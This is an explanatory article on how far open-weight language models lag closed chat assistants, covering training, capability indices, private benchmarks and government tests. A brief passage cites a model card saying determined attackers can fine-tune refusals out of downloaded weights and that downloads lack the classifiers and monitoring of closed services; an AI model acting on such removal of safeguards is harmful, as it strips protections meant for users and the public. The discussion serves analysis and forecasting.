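# When openly released language models will match frontier chat assistants: measurements, causes, forecasts and the dispute over refusals

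## Open-weight models, chat assistants and what "matching" means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the strongest models and keep them closed, which means they sell access through apps and programming interfaces but do not release the models themselves. Other developers, including Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, have released models that anyone can download and run, usually called open-weight models.

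Since OpenAI released its chat assistant ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers and forecasters have tried to predict when a downloadable model would be as good as the best closed one. Recent estimates put the best open-weight models a few months behind, but the figure depends heavily on what "as good" means. The question also matters for safety, because closed assistants decline some requests and sit behind filters, whereas anyone who has downloaded a model can retrain it and run it without a filter.

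### What a download contains

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. Training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the model's errors. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* describes a trained model as essentially one particular configuration of billions of these values. A large model's weights fill a file of several hundred gigabytes. Anyone with that file, code to run it and enough hardware can use the model.

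According to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, an organisation that has a copy of a model's weights can keep its data off other companies' servers. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, sometimes in hours on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). The developer cannot withdraw that copy, whereas the provider of a closed model may retire it with 60 days' notice and force every customer to switch.

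A weights file does not show how the developer made it, so "open weights" means less than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI based on the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system. To meet it, a developer must release the parameters, the complete code for preparing the data and training the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. An open-weight release usually supplies the parameters and little else. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers tested the definition on existing models, and Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Grok, Phi-2, Mixtral and Meta's Llama 2 failed because of missing components, licence terms or both.

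Some critics think even this bar is too low. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that the definition lets developers keep training data secret, although that data serves as a neural network's source code. The Initiative answers that the law often lets developers train on data they may not share, such as medical records, so a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

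The strongest downloadable models do not meet the existing definition. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, and none came with the data recipe the definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*. A forecast about "open source" models, read strictly, therefore covers a small and weaker group, but most forecasters use the phrase loosely for anything downloadable.

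### From base model to assistant

The first and longest stage of training produces a base model, which has learned to continue text and nothing more. Give it a question and it may well continue with further questions, because many web pages do. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the remedy that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

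1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned the base model GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts the researchers trained a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer a person would prefer.
3. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the weights so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

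Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI (2022) used the same methods to train ChatGPT on conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished its own training in early 2022.

Developers call everything after the base model post-training, and it has grown more elaborate since. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent case in full, because the Allen Institute for AI releases its data and code along with its weights. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on smaller amounts of mathematics, code and long documents. Post-training began with some 2.25 million example prompts and answers. The next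 stage used 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and trained the model to favour the better one directly, without a reward model. No person ranked these pairs; the better answer came from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model in the same family. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which programs checked mathematical answers and ran code against tests, while a language model graded open-ended chat. Training the base model took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The method is public, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same sequence for a later open release.

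Post-training also teaches models to refuse, meaning to decline certain requests. Developers instil this habit with examples, as they do politeness or good formatting. In the Olmo 3 data, just under 4 per cent of the prompts in the first post-training step, about 86,000, concern safety, as do about 6 per cent of those in the second. The habit is therefore stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. It was never perfectly reliable. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI warned that the model would sometimes comply with harmful instructions, and that training it to be more cautious also made it decline questions it could answer correctly.

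### What a closed service adds

ChatGPT is more than a set of weights. At launch, OpenAI already ran a separate filter, its Moderation API, to warn about or block certain kinds of content. The company has since added more checks. When it introduced the gpt-oss-safeguard models, OpenAI described small, fast classifiers that flag conversations in sensitive domains such as biology and self-harm, and a reasoning model that then checks the assistant's output against a detailed list of categories. In some launches, this safety reasoning has used as much as 16 per cent of total computing power. Closed providers can also monitor use and ban accounts.

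Other additions affect the quality of answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a router that keeps learning from users' behaviour and sends each request to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. Web search and code execution also depend on software outside the model.

A download includes none of this. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it published a "model card" instead of its usual "system card", explaining that other people would build the systems. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns developers that they may have to rebuild the protections found in OpenAI's own products. It adds that a determined attacker could fine-tune the refusals away, and that OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Comparing ChatGPT with a downloaded file therefore means comparing a finished product with its main component.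 Many published tests avoid part of this problem by calling both models through a programming interface, though that also leaves out some of what people pay for.

### How the question arose, and how its object changed

When ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, MIT Technology Review (2022) described it as a slick demonstration that still produced nonsense. On 24 February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of models, with the weights and the code to run them (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*). Willison (2023), in *Thoughts on AI safety in this era of increasingly powerful open source LLMs*, judged that the new downloadable models were well short of ChatGPT but could run on a laptop and "get the job done". Before LLaMA, Willison recalled, many people had assumed that a useful model needed a room full of expensive hardware.

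At that time a chat assistant answered questions in text. Willison already suspected that a model good enough to summarise a page would be good enough to use tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, and the industry went on to build models that did. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, DeepSeek's downloadable R1 followed four months later. By late 2025 Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking could make several hundred tool calls in a row, enough to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks step by step with little supervision.

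The measures used to compare models have changed too. METR, a research nonprofit, rates models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Mozilla estimates from METR's data, current to September 2026, that closed models can complete tasks of 8 to 12 hours at that rate. If a downloadable model equals the ChatGPT of 2022, it matches ChatGPT in the sense people meant then, but that is very little evidence that it does so in the sense people mean today.

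### Fixed and moving targets

Forecasters can set a fixed target by asking when an open-weight model will equal a particular past model. Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023), which opened on the forecasting site in September 2023, asked whether an equal of the original GPT-4 would be available for public download before 2025. GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model when it came out in March 2023. The question resolved "yes" on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

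Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to the same release with a different kind of prediction. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta's newest AI model to become the industry standard* quotes him as expecting that "future Llama models" would "become the most advanced in the industry". His target was the frontier, the best performance of any publicly available model at the time, which moves whenever a competitor releases something better. The prediction failed. By December 2025 Understanding AI judged every American open-weight model, including Meta's, weaker than the best Chinese ones. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still generally kept their most advanced models closed, and quoted a new essay in which Zuckerberg still described leadership for American open models as a goal.

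Whether "open models will catch up" is true depends on whether the target is a particular closed model or the current best model. If open-weight models stay exactly four months behind, every closed model has a downloadable equal four months after its release, but no open-weight model ever matches the best model available at the time. Someone who bet in 2023 that Meta would match GPT-4 within two years would have won, but would have lost a 2024 bet that Meta would go on to lead the field. The lag is the delay in months, and the score gap is the difference in points on a given date.

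### Four senses of "match"

Even a target fixed in advance can be disputed. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4*, a question on a prediction-market site, named three tests and the average score that Meta's model had to beat. Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4's listed scores on two of them, under somewhat different test conditions. Nobody had a usable score for the third, because its questions might have leaked into the training data. The market's creator left that test out, noted the model's higher rating in a public contest where users vote between anonymous answers, and resolved the question as "yes". The verdict was probably fair, but it rested partly on user votes rather than on test scores alone.

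Equal test scores are the easiest sense of "matching" to check, but the result depends on the choice of tests. OpenAI described its gpt-oss models as nearly level with its closed o4-mini on core reasoning benchmarks. Understanding AI reports that the larger gpt-oss model answered 16.8 per cent of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 50 per cent for the closed GPT-5.1 and 70 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

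Equal preference among users is different from equal test scores, and the two measures can move in opposite directions. Ouyang and colleagues found that the training which made people prefer their models also lowered scores on several public language tests, until they adjusted the method. When Ettinger and colleagues prolonged reinforcement learning on Olmo 3, its score on a 2025 mathematics competition rose from 72.5 to 78.1, but its score on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model instead of a person to judge chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

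Businesses more often ask whether a model is useful enough at work. The analyst firm RedMonk, in an analysis reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, argues that a model needs to pass a threshold of "good enough", and takes the Anthropic and OpenAI models of November 2025 as one marker of it. RedMonk judges that open-weight models reached that threshold between April and July 2026, five to eight months later, but there is no agreed test for it. Usefulness also depends on things outside the model. According to Mozilla figures reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, 73 per cent of large enterprises had adopted closed AI and 57 per cent open models. The newspaper attributes the difference mostly to the work of deploying and managing a model oneself.

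In the most demanding sense, perhaps the closest to what people imagined in 2023, a model must match the frontier while running on hardware the user owns. The largest open-weight models are far too big for this. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised processors. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below. Smaller models are improving quickly, though. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, reports the group's August 2025 finding that models able to run on a consumer GPU matched the frontier of a year earlier or less. It also gives an average lag of about four months in 2026 for open-weight models of any size. Somebody with one gaming computer may have to wait closer to a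 year than four months.

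## How many months behind: the general-ability indices

Measuring a lag in months requires a scale that covers models released years apart, and no single test provides one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was far more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. The paper therefore combines many tests into an index that places every model on one scale. Epoch AI publishes a running version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is the source of the four-month lag quoted above.

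### Putting many tests on one scale

The method gives each model *m* a single ability, $C_m$, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$. It predicts the model's score on the benchmark from the difference between ability and difficulty:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Models with much higher ability all score close to 100 per cent and those with much lower ability score close to zero, so the benchmark hardly separates models within either group.

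The steeper a benchmark's slope, the narrower its useful middle range. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On WeirdML, with a shallow slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39 per cent and a model at 150 should score 59. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25 and 72 per cent. Climbing from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

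Abilities and difficulties can't be observed directly, so a fitting program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of the possible pairings. Overlaps in which models took which tests make up for the missing scores. Suppose models A and B both took an old test, and B and C both took a newer one. B's two results show roughly how much harder the newer test is, which puts A and C on the same scale even though they never took the same test. The program isn't given release dates or training budgets, so any trend over time comes from the scores alone.

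The formula depends only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so adding ten to all of them changes no prediction. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). A score of 140 means nothing by itself, but a ten-point difference is meant to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the task length that METR measures.

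Ho and colleagues found that the frontier had been rising by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, or about 13 ECI points. Since the spring of 2024, the pace had been closer to 16 points a year.

Reducing each model to one number loses information, and the paper measures how much. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted values explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation in actual results. The errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

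A model's ECI can also change when the model has not, because every new result changes the whole fit. Epoch AI rated the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 at 139.6 in October 2025 and at 142.2 in May 2026. Differences between scores from different editions therefore partly reflect these revisions.

### Three months, four months or six

A graph of the best closed score and the best open-weight score over time has two lines that rise in steps. The horizontal distance between them is the lag, and the vertical distance is the score gap.

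In October 2025 Epoch AI averaged the horizontal distance between the two staircases over all the ability levels that both had reached since January 2023. It reported an average lag of three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.3). The average score gap was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14. Epoch AI counted near-ties as catching up, so it credited DeepSeek-V2 with matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. By the same rule, Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap in July 2024, and the gap stayed closed until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

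For its next estimate Epoch AI went day by day from 1 January to 28 May 2026:

1. For each day, find the open-weight model with the highest ECI available by then.
2. Draw benchmark scores at random from the full collection, putting each one back so that it can come up again, and refit the whole index to the new set. Repeat this many times. These "bootstrap samples" show how far a model's rating depends on which results happened to be in the collection.
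3. Compare the open-weight model with each earlier record-holding closed model, sample by sample. If the open-weight model wins in at least 5 per cent of the samples, treat it as having plausibly caught up.
4. Find the most recent date on which the best closed model of the time met that condition, and count the days since.

Over all those days, the lag averaged four months and the score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90 per cent interval from 7 to 11 points. This was still the group's latest general estimate in late November 2026.

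The 5 per cent rule is generous to open-weight models, because one that loses to a closed model in 94 samples out of 100 still counts as level with it. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The choice of rule can matter for a model such as Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 at 150.0 but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Under the strict rule, it had not reached Gemini 3 Pro, which was already five months old. But the interval around Kimi's score ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so a rule that allows for statistical uncertainty could easily count the two as level.

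The four-month figure is useful as roughly the lag that the data can establish with confidence, and the six-month figure as the gap between the best estimates. The 8-point score gap supports the longer figure, since it equals six or seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 13 to 16 points a year.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag grew. The earlier figure is an average over ability levels that open-weight models had already reached, whereas the later one is an average over days, including all the days spent waiting for the next open release. Four months also lies well inside the earlier interval. The two results are compatible with either a slight increase in the lag or no change.

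Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than either estimate. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Second, the index covers only models with enough public results, and the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

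### Looking back and looking forward

There are two ways to count the months. A backward-looking lag is how much earlier a closed model first reached the level of a given open-weight model. A forward-looking lag is how long it took for an open-weight model to match a given closed model.

Forward-looking and backward-looking lags can differ considerably for the same release. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart based on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, pairs it with GPT-5.4 and gives a backward-looking lag of 3.4 months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis start from GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and report that GLM-5.2 passed its score after six months. The tests also differ, but nearly all of the disagreement comes from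 the starting point, since OpenAI released GPT-5.4 almost three months after GPT-5.2. The forward-looking figure is more useful to someone waiting for open models to reach a fixed target, and the backward-looking one to someone who wants to know how dated today's downloads are.

Some closed models have no open-weight equal yet, so their forward-looking lag is known only as a minimum, such as "at least two months so far". Leaving those models out lowers the average, because long waits are the most likely to be unfinished. The bias is worst for recent releases, since a three-month-old closed model can enter the average only if an open-weight model matched it within three months. A chart of completed lags will therefore tend to bend downwards at its right-hand edge even if the true lag has not changed. Statisticians call unfinished waits "censored" and keep them in the calculation as minimums.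 Epoch's October 2025 average had a version of this problem, since it could not include levels that only closed models had reached.

The best-known case of an open-weight model catching up is DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 130 days (about 4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025, and many people took that as the day open-weight models drew level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) also puts R1 130 days behind. However, it looks back to the first closed model that matched *or exceeded* the open one, so R1 could have scored well below o1-preview and still have been 130 days behind.

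R1 scored lower on SemiAnalysis's tests. Cloutier and colleagues put it 12.1 points behind at the start of the reasoning era, on a scale where the era's best result is 100. The updated R1-0528 closed that gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the WeirdML benchmark, also finds that R1 did not catch up, though it calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. The claim that open models matched o1 in four months is therefore true of when a comparable kind of model appeared, but eight or nine months is the safer estimate for when scores became equal.

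### A lag that grows every day

Artificial Analysis has repeatedly changed the tests in its Intelligence Index, so a score from one version cannot stand beside a score from another. For comparisons across years the company has a separate Progress Index, built with item response theory, the family of methods to which the ECI formula also belongs. Raschka, who writes about and teaches the construction of language models, used this fixed index to date several flagship open-weight releases:

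| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

The lags show no steady trend. The two shortest are for the first model in the series and one released more than two years later. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, reached a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached almost six months earlier, in June.

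Other accounts describe Kimi K3.1 Pro as "three months behind" rather than 64 days, and both figures are right because they apply to different dates. Moonshot AI published the weights on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the same comparison gave a lag of 64 + 29 = 93 days. The lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops.

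Unlike the time lag, the score gap changes only when somebody releases a model. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368, which put Kimi K3.1 Pro 31 points behind and Ergo 45 points behind. If nobody had released a model the next day, Kimi's lag would have grown to 94 days, but its score gap would have stayed at 31 points.

Open-weight models have a smaller average lag if it is measured only on release days than if it is measured every day. Suppose a new best open-weight model appears every *R* days, and each is *L* days behind when it arrives. The lag then climbs from *L* to *L* + *R* before it drops again, so the average over all days is *L* + *R*/2. With releases every 60 days, each 64 days behind, the average is 94 days, about a month more than on release days.

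This probably explains much of the difference between Epoch's four months and the lower numbers in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. That chart plots only the 23 of 324 open models that beat every earlier open one, and it measures each against the earliest closed model at the same level. The gaps range from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3, which was released in December 2024 and measured against Claude 3 Opus. Release-day figures suit a developer who will switch to each new model at once, but the average over days is a better guide for an ordinary user.

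### Does catching up take half as long each time?

Cloutier and colleagues object to indices that stretch over many years. They argue that a benchmark separates the models of its day but stops being informative after developers train towards it. They therefore divide the history into early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras, each with its own set of benchmarks. They ran most of the tests themselves, scaled the results so that the era's best is 100, and took a plain average. The tests for the early scaling era cover school mathematics, short programming exercises and factual questions, while those for the agentic era cover long software tasks, web research and customer-service work.

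In their account, each era begins when a closed developer finds something new and jumps ahead. Rivals then work out what it did and close the gap. They claim that the time this takes has halved with each era.

The table sets out the pairs of models that the article names. The times for the early scaling era follow from release dates.

| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Months |
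|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 |
| Early scaling | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | 7.5 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1-preview and Opus 4.5 as the starting points, the lag is 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months, so it roughly halves from one era to the next. But three eras give only two ratios, and other reasonable choices change both. The 17 months are counted from March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers; counting from the launch of ChatGPT gives nearly 20. The article starts the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's own tests. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the lag fell from 8.5 months to 6, a drop of less than a third.

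GPT-4o is even harder to reconcile with the idea that open developers have become faster. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched it in 7.5 months (scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5), less time than R1-0528 took to match o1-preview in the following era. The starting gaps also differed. Llama 2 began 35.8 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, while R1 began 12.1 points behind the reasoning frontier. A smaller gap should take less time to close even if open developers have not become faster.

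The article answers one objection well. Closed developers might now spend longer on safety testing before a release, which would make open-weight models look closer than they are. But GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and even if Anthropic's Mythos model was finished in mid-February 2026, the related Fable model came out only 114 days later. The delay does not seem to have grown, so it cannot explain a falling trend in the lag. It does mean that every lag counted from release dates understates the distance to what the closed developers already have.

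A wider set of tests gives little support for halving. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a company blog post, computes monthly lags on 18 Artificial Analysis measures and finds that the average stayed almost flat, at just under five months. In coding, open-weight models went from about 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other measures the lag grew moderately. SemiAnalysis's tests for the agentic era lean heavily towards software work, so its trend may largely be the coding trend.

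Open-weight developers probably caught up faster in 2026 than in 2023, particularly on code and agent tasks. The evidence that the pace of catching up follows a regular law is much weaker. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on their composite, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to how easily developers can train for public benchmarks.

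### Mozilla's estimate from task lengths

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's task lengths instead of test scores. It fits one growth curve to closed models and another to open-weight ones, and finds that open-weight models reach a given task length about 4.4 months later. By its estimate, closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so the lag means they can handle tasks $2^{4.4/5.5}$, or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If the best closed model can complete a 12-hour task half the time, the best open-weight model should complete a task of about 7 hours equally often.

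Mozilla also estimates that open-weight models double their task length every 3.9 months, faster than closed ones. The lag would therefore change over time, and open models would catch up in about eleven months if both rates held. Either the 4.4-month lag holds only for one moment, because the gap is closing rapidly, or the difference in growth rates partly reflects a small sample of models. Mozilla calls its computation a simplified reproduction of METR's, which is a reason to lean towards the second explanation.

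Tom's Hardware notes that Mozilla's result is in line with Epoch's four months. This agreement is weak evidence, because only Epoch's figure depends on the generous 5 per cent rule. The sizes of the gaps also differ. At five ECI points per doubling, Epoch's average gap of 8 points would mean that closed models handle tasks three times as long, compared with Mozilla's 1.74 times. That conversion rate is rough and dates from the launch of the index, and by 1 September 2026 Mozilla read the ECI gap as only five points, which would imply a ratio of two. The two estimates are compatible, but neither is precise enough to confirm the other to within a month. Mozilla also has a stake in the answer. Its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware.

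Mozilla's breakdown by type of work is perhaps more useful than its average. Kimi K3 entered in first place in a contest where developers vote blind on website code. In professional knowledge work it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, so on the usual Elo scale Fable would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. The gap was much larger in a test of finding several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, where Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 per cent of them and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41 per cent. The lag is also long in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Open models may already be good enough for a web developer, while a law firm with very long case files could have to wait well over four months.

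## Private tests and government evaluations

Many of the tests behind these indices are public, so anyone can download the questions and often the answers. A model's scores can therefore rise without the model improving much in other respects, either because test questions slip into the training data unnoticed or because the developer deliberately trains on similar problems. Private benchmarks withhold the questions or the answers. This prevents accidental leaks but only hinders deliberate training, because developers still know roughly what the questions are like. If open-weight developers train towards public tests more than closed developers do, the general indices make open-weight models look better than they are.

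### Seventeen benchmarks, eight of them private

The most direct evidence is the 2026 study of 17 benchmarks mentioned earlier, which found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The nine public tests include GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields). The eight private ones include FrontierMath, WeirdML and METR's task lengths. The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and recorded when the first closed and first open-weight models crossed each one. About 110 crossings passed their checks.

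On both groups of tests, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and it has grown since. The groups share no benchmarks, so the shared trend is some evidence that the growth is real. But the 110 crossings are far from independent. R1 passed several thresholds that o1-preview had passed 4.3 months earlier, and the study counted this pair of models once on each benchmark, so the low point depends heavily on one pair of releases.

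The method also tends to overstate lags. When an open-weight model passes several thresholds at once, the average includes its lag at each one, even those that frontier models passed much earlier. Kimi K2.5 produced a lag of about ten months at one threshold on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, although the model was less than ten months behind the frontier. Since the researchers treated public tests in the same way, the ratio of nearly two to one between private and public lags is more trustworthy than either lag alone.

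The researchers describe several other weaknesses:

- **Missing results.** Few benchmarks have tested every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged, threshold by threshold, whether some untested model would probably have got there first. The researchers overruled it in several cases, always to let in a crossing that it had rejected.
- **Faulty hosting.** Testers who want to protect private questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Bugs at these companies can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing.
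- **Leaks to closed developers.** OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and testing through programming interfaces exposed some ARC-AGI questions to closed developers.
- **Lucky first crossings.** The first model to cross a threshold has often had a good run. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross early by luck.

The last three would all make the private lag look longer than it is. Missing results could make it look longer or shorter. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in a US government evaluation, but the study left this out because the test conditions differed from those for the official results. An official score at that level would have matched closed models from five months earlier, a much shorter lag than the study's private average.

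The effect of keeping a test private is also hard to separate from the effect of its subject matter. Reasoning tests had the longest lag of any category in the study, but all three were private.

An earlier analysis of WeirdML alone, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, is consistent with the study. It found that no open-weight model had matched the first o1 models on these unusual machine-learning tasks after 11 months, compared with a wait of 8.5 months on SemiAnalysis's tests.

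### Artificial Analysis changes its tests

In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced much of its Intelligence Index. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's article *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, and 12 points behind under version 5. Models do not get worse overnight, so the new tests must account for most of the change. Tests with private questions or hidden answers carried 60 per cent of the weight in version 5, up from 45 per cent in version 4.3, according to an Artificial Analysis post kept in The Code/X Archive.

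The 12 points separated Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, from Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46, whose weights Moonshot AI had not yet published. Among models that people could already download, IT之家 gives a top score of 32, shared by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. That was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and also below Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36. The 26-point gap was out of date within about a week, because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November.

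IT之家 attributes the wider gap to the removal of scores that developers had inflated by training on public questions. The breakdown of the index only partly supports this. The private share rose by a third while the score gap quadrupled. Of the two tests with the most striking gaps, Artificial Analysis lists HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions in the style of Humanity's Last Exam, as public. The other, Terminal-Bench-Science, which has models carry out scientific tasks by typing commands, appears to be public too.

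These two public tests may account for as much as 7.5 of the 12 points between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. On HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10 per cent, Opus scored 68 per cent and Kimi 37, a difference worth 3.1 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which has a weight of 15 per cent, Kimi scored 34 per cent and the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, 63, so the test accounts for at most 4.4 points of the gap between Kimi and Opus.

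Results on the private tests were mixed. FrontierCode 2.0 asks for changes to real open-source projects and gives no credit for a change with any fault that would make a maintainer reject it. Opus 5.5 led, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7. An open-weight developer did even better on AA-Briefcase, a fully private test built from multi-week office projects. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked the model second with 1543 Elo points, behind only Claude Fable 5 with 1574. With that gap, Fable should win about 54 per cent of direct comparisons.

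Difficulty probably explains at least as much of the wider gap as secrecy does, since the gap was also wider on a hard exam that was public. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the best open-weight models were 6 points behind on the whole index at the end of April, but 8 to 10 points behind on Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 34 to 36 per cent against 44 for the best closed model.

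A score gap four times as wide does not mean a lag four times as long. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still only 64 days behind on Artificial Analysis's separate Progress Index when its weights came out.

### GLM-5.2 in the American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models independently of their developers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* had put the lag at only 3.4 months. Both figures count back from GLM-5.2's release, so the difference comes from the tests.

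CAISI combined 15 benchmarks and 35 models using a method much like the ECI's, but with the same slope for every task. To deal with the hosting problem, its staff downloaded the weights, ran them on servers the government rented, and reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests before relying on the set-up. For the closed models, CAISI switched off the outside filters so that blocked answers would not lower their scores.

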